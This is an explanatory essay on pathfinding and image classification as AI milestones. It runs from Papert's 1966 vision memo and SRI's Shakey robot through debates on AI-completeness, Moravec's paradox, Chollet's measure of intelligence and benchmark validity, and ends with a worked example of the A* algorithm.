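# Pathfinding and Object Identification as AI Milestones, and What They Show About General Intelligence

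## The two problems and why they were taken as tests of intelligence

Pathfinding and object identification are two of the oldest problems in artificial intelligence (AI). Pathfinding means computing a route from a start to a goal through a space already described to the machine. A phone does this when it finds a route from a house to the railway station on a stored street map. Object identification means choosing a name for the object in an image from a fixed list, as a photo app does when it files a picture under "dog". Researchers now more often call it image classification. American laboratories took up both problems in the 1960s, and the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA (then called ARPA), paid for much of the work. Success came decades later, when driverless vehicles crossed a desert in 2005 and image classifiers achieved a lower error rate in 2015 than one published for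 humans.

The desert crossing required autonomous navigation, which means moving a real vehicle to a goal without human control. This takes sensing and steering as well as pathfinding. The phone that plans the trip to the station only has to find a route, but a driverless taxi making the same trip also has to detect the kerb and the cyclist, and steer.

Both tasks became milestones because people took the first solution as a sign of progress towards something larger. A benchmark is a fixed task with fixed data and a score, used simply to compare systems, like a spelling test that gives every pupil the same fifty words.

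The something larger was general intelligence, the ability to handle a wide range of tasks, including ones the builders did not prepare for. Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), in *DARPA's Impact on AI*, illustrate it with a person putting together a wooden desk. The person has to see which pieces are separate parts, follow the instructions, handle a screwdriver, notice that a drawer is going in upside down, and perhaps ask someone for help. A narrow system, by contrast, is one that its makers built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. The familiar case is a chess program, which may beat every human player and still offer no way for anyone to coach it in a different kind of task. (A single large language model of 2026 will write code, describe a photograph and translate a letter on request, so narrowness is not a property of machines as such.)

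### One summer for vision

Papert (1966), in *The Summer Vision Project*, laid out a plan for MIT's artificial intelligence group to build "a significant part of a visual system" with its summer workers. The memo carries the date 7 July. It divides the work into three stages:

- Figure-ground analysis splits a camera picture into regions that are likely objects, regions that are likely background, and "chaos".
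- Region description records the shape and surface of each region. Papert thought that nobody could do the figure-ground stage without a good deal of this, so in practice the two would run together.
- Object identification, the final goal, names the objects "by matching them with a vocabulary of known objects".

The proposed method started from surfaces rather than outlines. Programs would measure the light at each point through colour filters, join neighbouring points with constant surface properties into regions, and list each region's size, boundary and adjoining regions. They would then use rules to compare these lists with stored descriptions. A cylinder, for instance, would appear as one smooth convex face beside a face with two straight, parallel edges and two curved edges.

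The goal for July was to handle scenes of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders, each face with a uniform colour or texture, against a plain background. The goal for August was to handle objects with more difficult surfaces, such as a cigarette pack with writing on it, and then "tools, cups, etc." The memo divides the programming among eleven named people.

Papert asked for only part of a visual system that summer, though one complex enough to be "a real landmark" in pattern recognition. Still, the schedule went from plain bricks to cups in about eight weeks. He chose the task partly because it broke into sub-problems that people could work on separately, which assumes that vision can be divided that way. Eighteen years later, in *Robots That Rove*, Moravec (1984), a roboticist at Carnegie-Mellon University, still listed screwdrivers and teacups among the things that were formidably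 hard to pick out of the million numbers in a good camera image. He added that the first programs had not tried to do so and had kept to bright blocks on a dark tabletop.

### Shakey

The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California began a robot project in the same year, and ARPA sponsored it until 1972. Brachman, Gunning and Burke report that in the long term the agency wanted automatons that could gather, process and transmit battlefield information. In the shorter term it wanted a mobile machine that could do nontrivial tasks in a real environment. SRI built a motorised cart with a television camera, a range-finder and wire "cat-whisker" bump sensors, and a large stationary computer sent it commands by radio. The staff called it Shakey because it shook when it stopped.

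The environment was real, but SRI had arranged it carefully. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the project's technical reports, which describe the arrangement. Shakey's world was a set of rooms joined by doorways, with boxes to push and ramps to climb. For the first vision system, the staff painted every block and wedge an even red, grey or white, with no markings, and chose floor tiles without detectable markings. Light walls and regular overhead lighting removed nearly all shadows. Black paint had given better contrast, but the range-finder needed reflected light, so the staff switched to red, which looked dark to the camera and still returned enough of the beam.

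Brachman, Gunning and Burke describe the software as three layers. The lowest drove the motors and read the sensors, through commands such as ROLL and TILT. The middle layer combined those commands into actions such as GOTO and PUSH, and also held the vision routines. The top layer made plans. Nilsson's reprinted reports list five levels, and Raphael (1972), in *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute*, lists four. The counts differ only in whether they treat the vehicle and the program that supervised each plan as separate levels.

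The planner, STRIPS, kept a list of facts about the world. Each action had a precondition, some facts to delete and some facts to add. Before going through a door, for instance, Shakey had to be next to the door, and the door had to be clear. Afterwards, STRIPS replaced the old room with the new one as the robot's location. To reach a goal, STRIPS looked for an action that would add the wanted fact, then for actions that would satisfy that action's precondition, and so on back to the current state. A typical plan had six steps.

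Pathfinding inside a room fell to a routine called FINDPATH. If a box stood on the straight line to the goal, FINDPATH computed lines that just grazed the box from either end and used the points where they crossed as places to turn. It accepted the route with the fewest straight legs, even where another was shorter, to save computing and driving time. (SRI's better-known A* algorithm, which finds shortest routes, came out of the same project.)

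One task in Nilsson's collection shows the layers working together. An operator types an order in English to block a particular door with box 2. STRIPS produces a five-step plan: go to a door, go through it, go to a second door, go through it, and push the box into place. The experimenters then put an extra box in front of the second door. A camera routine detects that the way is blocked, and another routine adds the new box to the stored model. Because STRIPS has saved its plan with blanks for the particular rooms and doors, the supervising program can fill them in differently and send the robot through another room.

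That recovery is impressive for about 1971, though the report describes what the team expected from an experiment it had not yet run. An earlier version of Shakey, finished in 1969, had no such feedback, and Raphael says the slightest error during a long plan would make the whole system "fall apart". Moravec remembered that Shakey "physically ran very rarely". Its best feat was to push a wedge against a platform, drive up it and shove a block off the top, but it did this only piecemeal.

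The robot's limited vision is more telling. SRI decided at the outset not to do extensive research on visual pattern recognition, because the team judged existing methods "more than adequate" for an environment that would tax its planning programs. The finished system never required a general analysis of a scene. Each vision routine returned one kind of fact: whether the path was clear, where the robot stood, or exactly where a certain box was. To locate a box, the program aimed the camera at the box's approximate position and erased everything above the line where, according to the model, the wall met the floor. It then identified the floor by size, shape, brightness and position, and took suitable neighbouring regions to be faces of the box. The method required at least two of the box's lower corners to be in view and the robot's own position to be known to about a foot. Even so, Moravec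 estimated that finding a block and a ramp in a simple scene took about an hour.

None of this is object identification in Papert's sense. The program added any unknown thing on the floor to the model as another box and assumed, "perhaps optimistically" in the report's words, that the robot could push it. The 1969 version chose between kinds of object, but only very few. Raphael explained that if a scene could contain only a rectangular object or a triangular one, a program only had to look for pairs of parallel lines. One of the project's reports described its first step towards a general visual capability as "very small indeed".

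### Why the tasks seemed to need general intelligence

The plans of 1966 suggest that researchers did not think vision required general intelligence. MIT gave the problem to summer workers, and SRI thought its existing methods would be enough. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, AI scientists expected seeing machines to be easy to build, by matching shapes against stored images. This must be partly because people see without effort and cannot observe how they do it. The view that these tasks needed general intelligence developed later, as programs failed.

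The ease with which people do these tasks then became a reason to see them as tests of intelligence. Almost any small child can find a ball under a chair, but programmers could not reproduce the skill. Because it was so common and yet so hard to program, it looked more like a basic part of intelligence than a trick like playing chess.

The failures also seemed to have a common cause in missing knowledge. Raphael wrote that his group had become "increasingly aware" of how much knowledge their programs had to contain, since a program can extract far more from a picture when it already has information about what is likely to be in it. Brachman, Gunning and Burke make the same point about the desk. To see a board and a drawer as separate parts, a person needs to know about physical objects and how they fit together. If seeing depends on background knowledge, and there is no obvious limit to which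 knowledge might matter, then a complete solution to vision starts to look like a complete intelligence.

Programmers called problems of this sort "AI-complete". The Jargon File, a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, applies the term to any problem whose solution presupposes "the synthesis of a human-level intelligence". Its two examples are understanding and speaking a natural language, and "The Vision Problem", building a system that can see as well as a human. Such a system would, for example, be able to explain what is going on in any family photograph as well as a relative could. LessWrong's *AI-complete* page credits the term to the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo, who modelled it on "NP-complete", a term from the mathematics of computing.

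The term "AI-complete", borrowed from "NP-complete", makes the idea sound somewhat more rigorous than it is. Mathematicians can prove that a problem is NP-complete, and the proof guarantees that a fast method for that problem would yield a fast method for every other problem in a large class. The Jargon File calls vision AI-complete because all attempts up to 2003 had foundered on the amount of context and "intelligence" they seemed to require. A later attempt could succeed without anyone building a human-level mind. The Vision Problem is also much bigger than Papert's final goal. Seeing as well as a person includes judging distances, following movement and working out what people are doing, and a system might choose the right name from a fixed list without doing any of these.

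Navigation seemed to test intelligence because a moving robot keeps meeting situations its programmers did not list, and dealing with those is close to what people mean by general intelligence. Moravec imagined sending a robot along a corridor to fetch a cup from the room behind the third door. Posters and poor light hide the second door from the door-recognising program, so it counts one door too few and the robot heads through the fourth door, which leads to a stairwell. This happens even though no single component has made a serious mistake.

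Moravec went further and argued that intelligence "seems to follow from mobility". Plants don't move about and show no sign of intelligence. Most molluscs are sedentary shellfish, while the octopus and the squid move about and have big brains and excellent eyes. He concluded that mobile robots were the likeliest route to common-sense reasoning and to learning from the senses. The animal evidence is suggestive, but it shows that a brain's benefits outweigh its burdens in animals that move. Engineers could still find another way to make a machine cross a room.

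Moravec's own history of the field includes such a case. The Stanford Cart, a cheaper robot from about the same time as Shakey, eventually found its way across cluttered rooms and a loading dock, where vision methods designed for painted blocks were, in his words, "completely inappropriate". It moved a metre at a time, with about fifteen minutes of computing before each move, so a trip of twenty metres took five hours. But it worked in places that nobody had painted for it, and its vision system "did no object modelling". It mapped the obstacles in three dimensions and steered between them without identifying any of them. So by 1980 there was already some evidence that a machine could navigate autonomously, in a modest way, with very little of the knowledge that people bring to the task.

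### Moravec's paradox

Moravec was struck most by which tasks had turned out to be hard. The early reasoning programs played games, proved theorems and solved calculus problems "almost on the first try". Then researchers connected cameras and mechanical arms to more powerful computers, wrote larger programs, and got systems that could sometimes, with luck, find a block and grab it. In a later essay, *The Universal Robot* (1991), he compared the reasoning programs to college freshmen and said that the robots, when they failed, performed much worse than a six-month-old child.

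Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* made the general claim, now known as Moravec's paradox, that it is fairly easy to give a computer adult-level performance at checkers or intelligence tests, and difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He attributed this to evolution, since brains have had about a billion years to improve at sensing and moving but perhaps less than a hundred thousand to practise abstract thought. In his view, reasoning feels hard because people are new to it, and it works only because the much older machinery for sensing and moving supports it.

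Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has tested the claim and that it would be hard to test fairly. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is. Many others are hard for both, and he gives predicting stock prices as an example. AI researchers rarely discuss either kind because they don't find them very interesting. With those tasks left out, the rest will appear to support the paradox whether or not it is true. He also points out that vision was once a standard example of the paradox, but people stopped using it after object recognition improved sharply around 2012.

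This criticism seems right if the paradox is treated as a law. Moravec's observation about the 1960s and 1970s still holds, since the same few laboratories did find theorem-proving easier than finding a block. The criticism also applies to milestones in general, because they come from the same selected group of tasks that people can do, that machines cannot yet do, and that researchers think are worth attempting.

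How much a milestone proves depends a good deal on how one reads Moravec's observation. If it means that perception and movement are the deep part of intelligence and reasoning is a thin layer on top, then most of the work of building general intelligence is done once a machine can see and move around. If it means only that what is hard for people can differ from what is hard for machines, then the number of years a task went unsolved is weak evidence of how much intelligence it takes. Since Shakey's day, optimists have argued that when a machine does a hard task that seemed to need general intelligence, general intelligence is nearer. A forecast attributed to MIT's Marvin Minsky in 1970 put human-level machines less than a decade away.

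## Arguments about what one solved task can show

A few optimists have concluded from a solved task that the machine must already have general intelligence, because nothing less could have solved it. Many more have concluded only that general intelligence is closer than it was, which is harder to test.

### If vision was AI-complete

The bolder claim holds if the task is AI-complete, meaning that only a machine with general intelligence could solve it. If vision is AI-complete and engineers have solved it, then the system they built cannot be narrow. Anyone who thinks the system is narrow has to deny either that vision is AI-complete or that engineers have solved it.

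Whether to reject the premise or the claim that vision was solved depends on what "vision" means. If it means Papert's final goal, naming objects from a fixed vocabulary, then the image classifiers of 2015 could do that and nothing else, so the premise looks false. If it means the Jargon File's much larger Vision Problem, then vision had not been solved, since no classifier of 2015 could explain a family photograph, and the premise went untested.

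A general-purpose model of 2026 can describe such a photograph, but it isn't a narrow system, so the contradiction doesn't arise. This is weak evidence that the Vision Problem needs general intelligence, since someone could still build a system that explains photographs and does nothing else.

Chess is a clearer case, because nobody disputes that machines play it well. In 1973 Allen Newell, one of the field's pioneers, listed what the game involves in people, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Chollet (2019) points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that researchers assumed a chess machine would need those abilities too. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter argued that winning at chess would require general intelligence, as Roitblat (2025) recalls in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*. Hofstadter's premise proved wrong in 1997, when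 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion by searching through a tree of moves and counter-moves.

Roitblat calls the underlying mistake affirming the consequent. The fact that a machine with general intelligence could play chess doesn't imply that a machine that plays chess has general intelligence, just as a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained. The AI-complete argument avoids this fallacy by including the premise that *only* general intelligence could do the task. Nobody had proved that premise for chess or vision, and people believed it largely because all the good chess players they had met were human.

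Roitblat uses the point against claims that current models are close to general intelligence. It applies equally to claims that a method is narrow, because a success doesn't show whether the method behind it was general or narrow. Finding out requires examining the method or trying it on something else.

### The first-step fallacy

The milder claim, that each success brings general intelligence nearer, also has critics. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called it the "first-step fallacy", a term the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes Dreyfus's definition of the fallacy as the claim that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" towards AI since their first programs, so even a trivial improvement brings them closer. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was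 making progress towards landing on the moon.

A monkey that climbs a tree gets closer to the moon, but climbing will never get it there because reaching the moon takes a rocket. Likewise, a program's score can rise through a method that will never lead to general intelligence. Calling a solved task a first step assumes that the steps lead all the way, which is the point in dispute.

One of Dreyfus's cases was STUDENT, Daniel Bobrow's program from the early 1960s, which solved algebra problems written in English by turning the sentences into equations. The only meaning it could represent was one relation, equality, and five arithmetic operations. Given the equation "distance equals speed times time", it could solve a new class of problems, but it could not use that equation twice in the same problem because it could not match each distance with the right speed. Bobrow still presented STUDENT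 as a first step towards talking with computers in ordinary language. Dreyfus noted that five years later nobody had produced the promised extension.

Dreyfus also had a reason to doubt that there was a continuum. Some activities, such as tic-tac-toe, have explicit rules that hold in any context, while others, such as translating prose or guessing riddles, depend on a context that nobody has spelled out. He thought success with the rule-bound kind was no evidence about the everyday kind, and he argued that digital computers could never manage the everyday kind. That prediction failed, since language models running on digital computers now routinely translate prose. Its failure doesn't support Bobrow's inference, though, because today's translation systems were not developed from STUDENT's equations.

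Papert, at MIT, answered Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968). Dreyfus was certainly open to the objection that a critic's failure to imagine a program for some task is no evidence that none exists.

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, applies the first-step criticism to more recent systems. Her examples include Deep Blue, which commentators took for the start of an AI revolution, Watson, which IBM presented as the beginning of a new era in computing, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which was called a "step toward general intelligence". She agrees with Dreyfus that the obstacle on the supposed continuum has always been common sense, the background knowledge that people use without noticing.

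Richard Ngo (2021), an AI researcher, replied in an online discussion of her paper that GPT-3 was a poor example because it had shown few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the request, without retraining. He accepted that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with little, but argued that a system with this ability has started to close that gap. Later developments support Ngo's view. Later language models became the general-purpose models of 2026, so "step toward general intelligence" now looks like a fair description of GPT-3, while Deep Blue led to very little outside games.

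So some early successes do lead to further progress, and the word "fallacy" is too strong if it suggests that early success is never evidence. *The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point. It compares the error to treating an ascent of Everest as a good start on a trip to the moon. It also describes the opposite error, which is to keep working on the real problem without success when work on related problems would reveal its key parts. Neither description helps people decide, at the time, which error they are making, because they would need a way to tell which successes will lead to further progress.

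### Buying skill

Chollet, then a researcher at Google, offers such a way. He distinguishes skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which he takes to be how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A high score measures only skill, which developers can increase by writing their own knowledge of the task into the system or by giving it an enormous amount of practice data.

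Chollet's example of gaining skill through more data is a lookup table that stores past situations with the right response to each. In a new situation, it finds the closest stored one and copies the response. With enough entries, such a table could "solve" any video game, but adding entries would not help it with situations far from those it has stored. Chollet saw the same pattern in OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play at the game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players well below champion level found ways to beat it reliably.

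The formal version separates the learner from its product. An "intelligent system" goes through training on a task and turns out a "skill program", which then faces the test by itself. For a neural network, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. Chollet measures information by algorithmic complexity, written H: the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of bits. H(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that produces a when it already has b. In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system over a range of tasks is

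I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

where

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value that the person measuring puts on solving it.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training that brings the system up to skill θ, and p(C) is its probability. The sum Σ runs over all such curricula, so a system that only sometimes reaches the required skill scores lower.
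- GD, generalisation difficulty, is the share of the shortest good solution that remains to be found by someone who already has the starting system and the shortest program that does perfectly in training: H(solution | training solution, starting system) / H(solution). (Chollet's wording calls this the share "explained" by those two things, but his formula gives the share left over, which is what the argument needs.)
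- P, priors, is the share of the solution that the system contains before training: [H(solution) − H(solution | starting system)] / H(solution).
- E, experience, adds up the new and relevant information that the system receives at each training step, again as a share of H(solution). A slow learner that needs the same lesson many times can run up a total above 1.

In Chollet's sense, a task has generalisation difficulty when the simplest rule that fits the training data fails on new cases. In his example, the point −0.75 on a line is labelled False, and the points −0.1 and 0.15 are labelled True. A learner trained on −0.75 and 0.15 can classify both correctly with the short rule "True if above zero", but that rule gets −0.1 wrong. A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets −0.1 right.

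In an invented example, two systems reach the same skill on a task whose generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both. The first had priors and experience totalling 0.5, so its fraction is 1. The second needed a total of 2, so its fraction is 0.25. By this measure, the first system is four times as intelligent as the second, although they are equally skilled at the task.

A hand-written pathfinding routine like Shakey's FINDPATH scores almost nothing on Chollet's measure, however good its routes are. Its programmers supplied the whole solution, so P is close to 1 and the routine doesn't need to generalise. An image classifier gets its skill mostly from labelled pictures, which count as experience. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn many different kinds of new skills.

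Chollet accepts a theory from developmental psychology that humans are born with assumptions about objects and the geometry of space, which help them find their way around. People can find a nearly shortest tour through a small set of points on a page almost at a glance. When researchers asked for the *longest* tour instead, people did worse than a very simple rule of thumb. Part of human skill at seeing and route-finding therefore comes from evolution, and by this measure it is not very good evidence of general intelligence, even in people.

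One good reply is that the formula yields no score for any real system. Nobody can calculate H exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every string. Chollet offers the formula as a "useful North Star" and hopes for computable approximations. Another good reply is that the formula is a definition, and people can choose others. Somebody who wants a machine to read X-rays, for example, may not care how many X-rays it took to train it. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions, including learning efficiency, and prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions. Following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, Chen holds that such definitions are more or less satisfactory, and that it makes little sense to call one right or wrong.

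The point about buying skill still holds despite these replies, because it does not depend on the formula. If a score could have come from a lookup table or from the programmers' own knowledge, nobody can predict from the score alone how the system will do on the next task. But the same reasoning implies that few-shot learning, which is learning a new task from little data, does count as evidence. In 2019 Chollet thought deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data, produced something like a very large lookup table. He left open that its descendants might generalise more strongly, but held that this would have to be measured directly.

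### What a benchmark measures

A separate objection is that benchmarks said to measure general abilities lack construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue this in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that promises to show everything in the world, and finds a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall and finally a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

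Raji and colleagues begin with how benchmark tasks are chosen. If a benchmark measured a general ability, its makers would have picked the tasks systematically, from a theory of that ability, but the paper finds that makers mostly took what was convenient. Its main cases are ImageNet, the picture collection behind the 2015 result, and GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. GLUE's makers asked colleagues informally for ideas, received 30, and discarded many for practical reasons such as licensing and awkward file formats. The eight or nine tasks that remained all required judgements about single sentences or pairs of sentences, in English. A system could do well on all of them without understanding language in any sense a linguist would recognise.

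Any dataset also comes from particular places, times and people, which an average score hides. The paper quotes Kiri Wagstaff's remark that 80% accuracy might satisfy a botanist sorting irises, while someone about to eat a wild mushroom would want 99% or more. Researchers then begin to compete on the benchmark, and people come to use its name without regard to what it tests. When a Microsoft model passed the human score on GLUE's successor in 2021, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

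Mitchell traces the problem of misleading names to a 1976 complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott that programmers would call a program's main loop UNDERSTAND and then believe that it understood. He suggested they call it G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that it did. Benchmark names raise the same problem, because a machine beating humans at "reading comprehension" makes headlines, while the same result on "dataset G0034" would not.

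Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks but tie each one to a concrete, well-defined task. For broader questions, they recommend other methods, such as targeted sets of test items, close analysis of errors, and removing parts of a system to see what each contributes. They also say that adding more tasks would not fix a "general" benchmark.

This last claim seems too strong. Every test is a finite sample, and a driving test can be informative without including every road. Short tests are informative about people because a person's abilities tend to be correlated. Roitblat gives the example of vocabulary, which is some indication of a child's intelligence because brighter children tend to learn more words. A language model's designers choose its vocabulary, so the same test doesn't indicate its intelligence. For machines, we need separate evidence that performance on the sample reflects the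 wider ability, and results from a larger and better-chosen sample would be part of that evidence.

### The AI effect

Defenders of milestones complain that critics never accept a result. The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'". People call this the AI effect, or moving the goalposts. If the complaint is right, sceptical arguments deserve little weight, because the sceptics would have made them whatever the machine did.

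Chollet answers that the critics were right to change their standard. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it at a high level must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can learn much else. Skill at chess is therefore a sign of general ability in people. It isn't in a chess program, which gets the skill in a different way and reflects the intelligence of the engineers who wrote it. Chollet says that people who complain of an AI effect are confusing the process of intelligence with its product.

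Togelius (2020), in *A very short history of some times we solved AI*, somewhat sarcastically lists past successes that caused excitement about AI. He starts in 1956 with the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, and ends with GPT-3. He thinks each was a real advance, and that moving the goalposts is "not really a problem", since people learn from each success whether the task needed intelligence after all.

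That is a reasonable defence of changing one's mind, but a critic who decides only afterwards that the task didn't need intelligence can never be proved wrong. It is more honest to say in advance what would count, as Chollet did by publishing a benchmark called ARC along with his definition. Its puzzles are meant to test how well a solver handles tasks it has not seen before. Even so, in 2025 Roitblat mentioned OpenAI's announced "breakthrough" on ARC in a paper arguing that no benchmark can show generality, which is perhaps another example of the criticism McCorduck described.

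### Whether the parts add up

Togelius then makes a more radical claim, that "there is probably no such thing as general intelligence." He argues that people have a collection of strategies for different problems, and that they seem general to themselves because they built a world full of problems that suit them. Marvin Minsky held a related view of the mind as a large collection of special-purpose programs. In 1968 he defined AI as the science of getting machines to do tasks "that would require intelligence if done by humans".

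If intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, each solved task is progress because it makes the collection more complete. Pathfinding and object identification are two pieces that nobody has to build again. The first-step objection is then much weaker, because general intelligence would not require a separate breakthrough. This view fits some of the evidence, since people are specialised, as the longest-tour problem shows. It has more trouble explaining how people handle new tasks. A collection of finished programs can't do a task that none of them covers, whereas people regularly learn to do things they did not evolve to do, such as playing the piano.

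In *DARPA's Impact on AI*, Brachman, Gunning and Burke stand between the two camps. They agree that a generally intelligent system needs perception, knowledge, reasoning, learning and action, and that each takes long, specialised research. But they report that even with outstanding progress on every part, "simplistic aggregation" of the results in one system does not produce intelligence. They think the way the parts use and depend on one another matters most.

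A mobile robot shows what they mean. Its vision has to draw on what the robot knows to interpret a scene, and its planner needs the result in a form it can act on. After each action, the robot must look again to see what happened before planning the next. Learning can't be a separate module either, because what the robot learns in one place changes what it should see and conclude elsewhere. Ordinary systems integration ensures that pieces of software can exchange data, but it doesn't solve the hard part, which is keeping the system's beliefs consistent when they come from many sources. In their view, a database of every known fact would not be intelligent until something could apply those facts to a real situation and keep them up to date.

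If they are right, the value of a solved component depends on whether other components can use it. A classifier that returns the word "cup" is of limited use to a robot that needs to know where the handle is. Their evidence is mostly long experience and examples. They also had a stake in the idea, because they worked in the DARPA office that ran a programme on integrated systems from 2002. They say that a generally intelligent system need not have separable parts at all, so the integration might come from training one large network instead of from an engineer's design.

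### When the method is general

The best argument for taking milestones seriously is that the method that produced one successful system may work on other tasks. A classifier that names dogs will never play chess, but the procedure that trained it might also train a chess player. In 2019, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that over the decades, general methods that use growing computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge of the task. He called this related observation "the bitter lesson", bitter because researchers put so much work into that knowledge. If he is right, the important thing about a milestone is whether a general method reached it, since such a method may achieve more with more computing power.

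*Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, a LessWrong post from 2021, uses this kind of argument against Mitchell. It argues that success at one game made a whole class of similar problems accessible, which is how DeepMind got so quickly from AlphaGo, its Go program, to MuZero, which also played Atari video games. Chollet had written in 2019 that AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero had found no use beyond board games. MuZero therefore did widen the range, but only to another kind of game. The review still accepts that the first-step fallacy is real, and adds that researchers tend to fit their methods too closely to their current task.

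Mitchell herself gives stronger evidence for the general-method argument. She writes that deep neural networks were behind all the major AI advances of the previous decade, including speech recognition, translation, image recognition, game playing and protein folding. These tasks have little in common, so it is hard to dismiss a method that works on all of them as useful only for identifying objects.

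Roitblat would object that the phrase "the method" obscures a great deal of human work. He lists what people supply to a generative model, including the training data, the number and types of layers, the training task, the measure of progress and the choice of problem. The machine, he says, only adjusts its parameters. This understates the importance of the adjustment, since all the network's information about dogs comes from it. Still, if a team has to redesign the system for each new task, much of the generality belongs to the team. That explanation becomes less plausible as the same system performs more unrelated tasks without redesign.

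### How far a success should move belief

An example with made-up numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose someone gives a research approach a 10% chance of leading to general intelligence. If it does, the approach has a 90% chance of solving some hard task. If it doesn't, the chance is still 60%, because a narrow trick, a lot of data or clever engineering may be enough.

The approach then solves the task. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, divides the probability that the approach leads there and solves the task by the total probability that it solves the task: (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63, or about 14%. This is up from 10%, so the success is only weak evidence that the approach leads there.

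Suppose instead that the approach solves ten unrelated tasks without redesign, and that the chance of this is 0.5 if the approach leads to general intelligence and 0.02 if it doesn't. The same calculation then gives a probability of 0.05 / 0.068, or about 74%, that the approach leads to general intelligence.

| What happens | Chance if the approach leads to general intelligence | Chance if it does not | Belief afterwards (from 10%) |
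| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It solves one task | 0.9 | 0.6 | about 14% |
| It fails at that task | 0.1 | 0.4 | about 3% |
| It solves one task that looked within easy reach | 0.9 | 0.85 | about 10.5% |
| It solves ten unrelated tasks without redesign | 0.5 | 0.02 | about 74% |

How much the belief changes depends on the ratio between the two chances, which is 1.5 for the single task and 25 for the ten tasks. Success at an extremely hard task can still be weak evidence if a narrow approach would have been almost as likely to succeed. Most of the disagreements above are about how likely a narrow approach is to succeed. Dreyfus and Chollet give reasons to think this chance is high for any single task, and the bitter lesson gives a reason to think it falls when one method keeps working.

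The ten tasks also have to be unrelated. If each success were independent of the others, with the single-task chances of 0.9 and 0.6, ten in a row would raise the belief to about 86%. But the same shortcut might solve ten kinds of picture puzzle, and then the tenth success would add almost no evidence beyond the first.

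## What the A* pathfinding algorithm proves, and what its user must supply

A* (pronounced "A star"), the pathfinding method that came out of the Shakey project, is general in the sense that it works on any graph. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links, called arcs, each of which has a cost. On a road map, the nodes are towns, the arcs are roads, and the costs are the lengths of the roads. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, also listed telephone routing, circuit-board layout and theorem-proving as problems of the same form.

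Before A*, mathematicians had methods that always found the shortest path, but they paid less attention to how much computing these took. AI programmers used special knowledge of the problem to reduce the computing, but they generally couldn't guarantee the shortest path. A* also uses this kind of knowledge, but it still guarantees the shortest path.

### A worked example

For every node n that it reaches, A* stores g(n), the cost of the cheapest route it has found so far from the start to n. The user supplies h(n), an estimate of the cost remaining from n to the goal. On a road map, h(n) could be the straight-line distance, since no road between two towns can be shorter than that. The sum

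f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

estimates the cost of the best complete route through n.

A node is "open" if A* has reached it but has not yet followed the arcs out of it. At each step, A* takes the open node with the lowest f, follows its arcs (this is called expanding the node) and computes f for the nodes at the other ends. If it finds a new path to a node it had already reached, and that path gives a lower g, it updates the node's g. It stops when the open node with the lowest f is the goal.

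Suppose a map has a start S, a goal G and two places between them, A and B. The road from S to A has length 2, S to B 5, A to B 2, A to G 7 and B to G 3. The estimated distances to G, written h, are 6 from S, 5 from A, 3 from B and 0 from G itself.

| Step | Node taken | Open nodes afterwards, with g + h = f |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | S | A: 2 + 5 = 7; B: 5 + 3 = 8 |
| 2 | A | B: 4 + 3 = 7 (now by way of A); G: 9 + 0 = 9 |
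| 3 | B | G: 7 + 0 = 7 (now by way of B) |
| 4 | G | A* stops and returns S–A–B–G, at cost 7 |

A* finds a route to G in step 2, at cost 9. It keeps searching because B has an f of 7, which means a route through B might cost as little as 7. It finds that route in step 3.

Now suppose the user's estimate for B is 7 instead of 3. The true cost from B to G is 3, so the estimate is too high. B then has an f of 12 after step 1 and 11 after step 2, while G has an f of 9. A* takes G next and returns S–A–G, at cost 9. It doesn't find the lower-cost route because it never expands B.

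### The optimality theorem

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that A* finds a lowest-cost route whenever a route exists, provided that the estimate h(n) never exceeds the true remaining cost and every arc costs at least some fixed positive amount δ.

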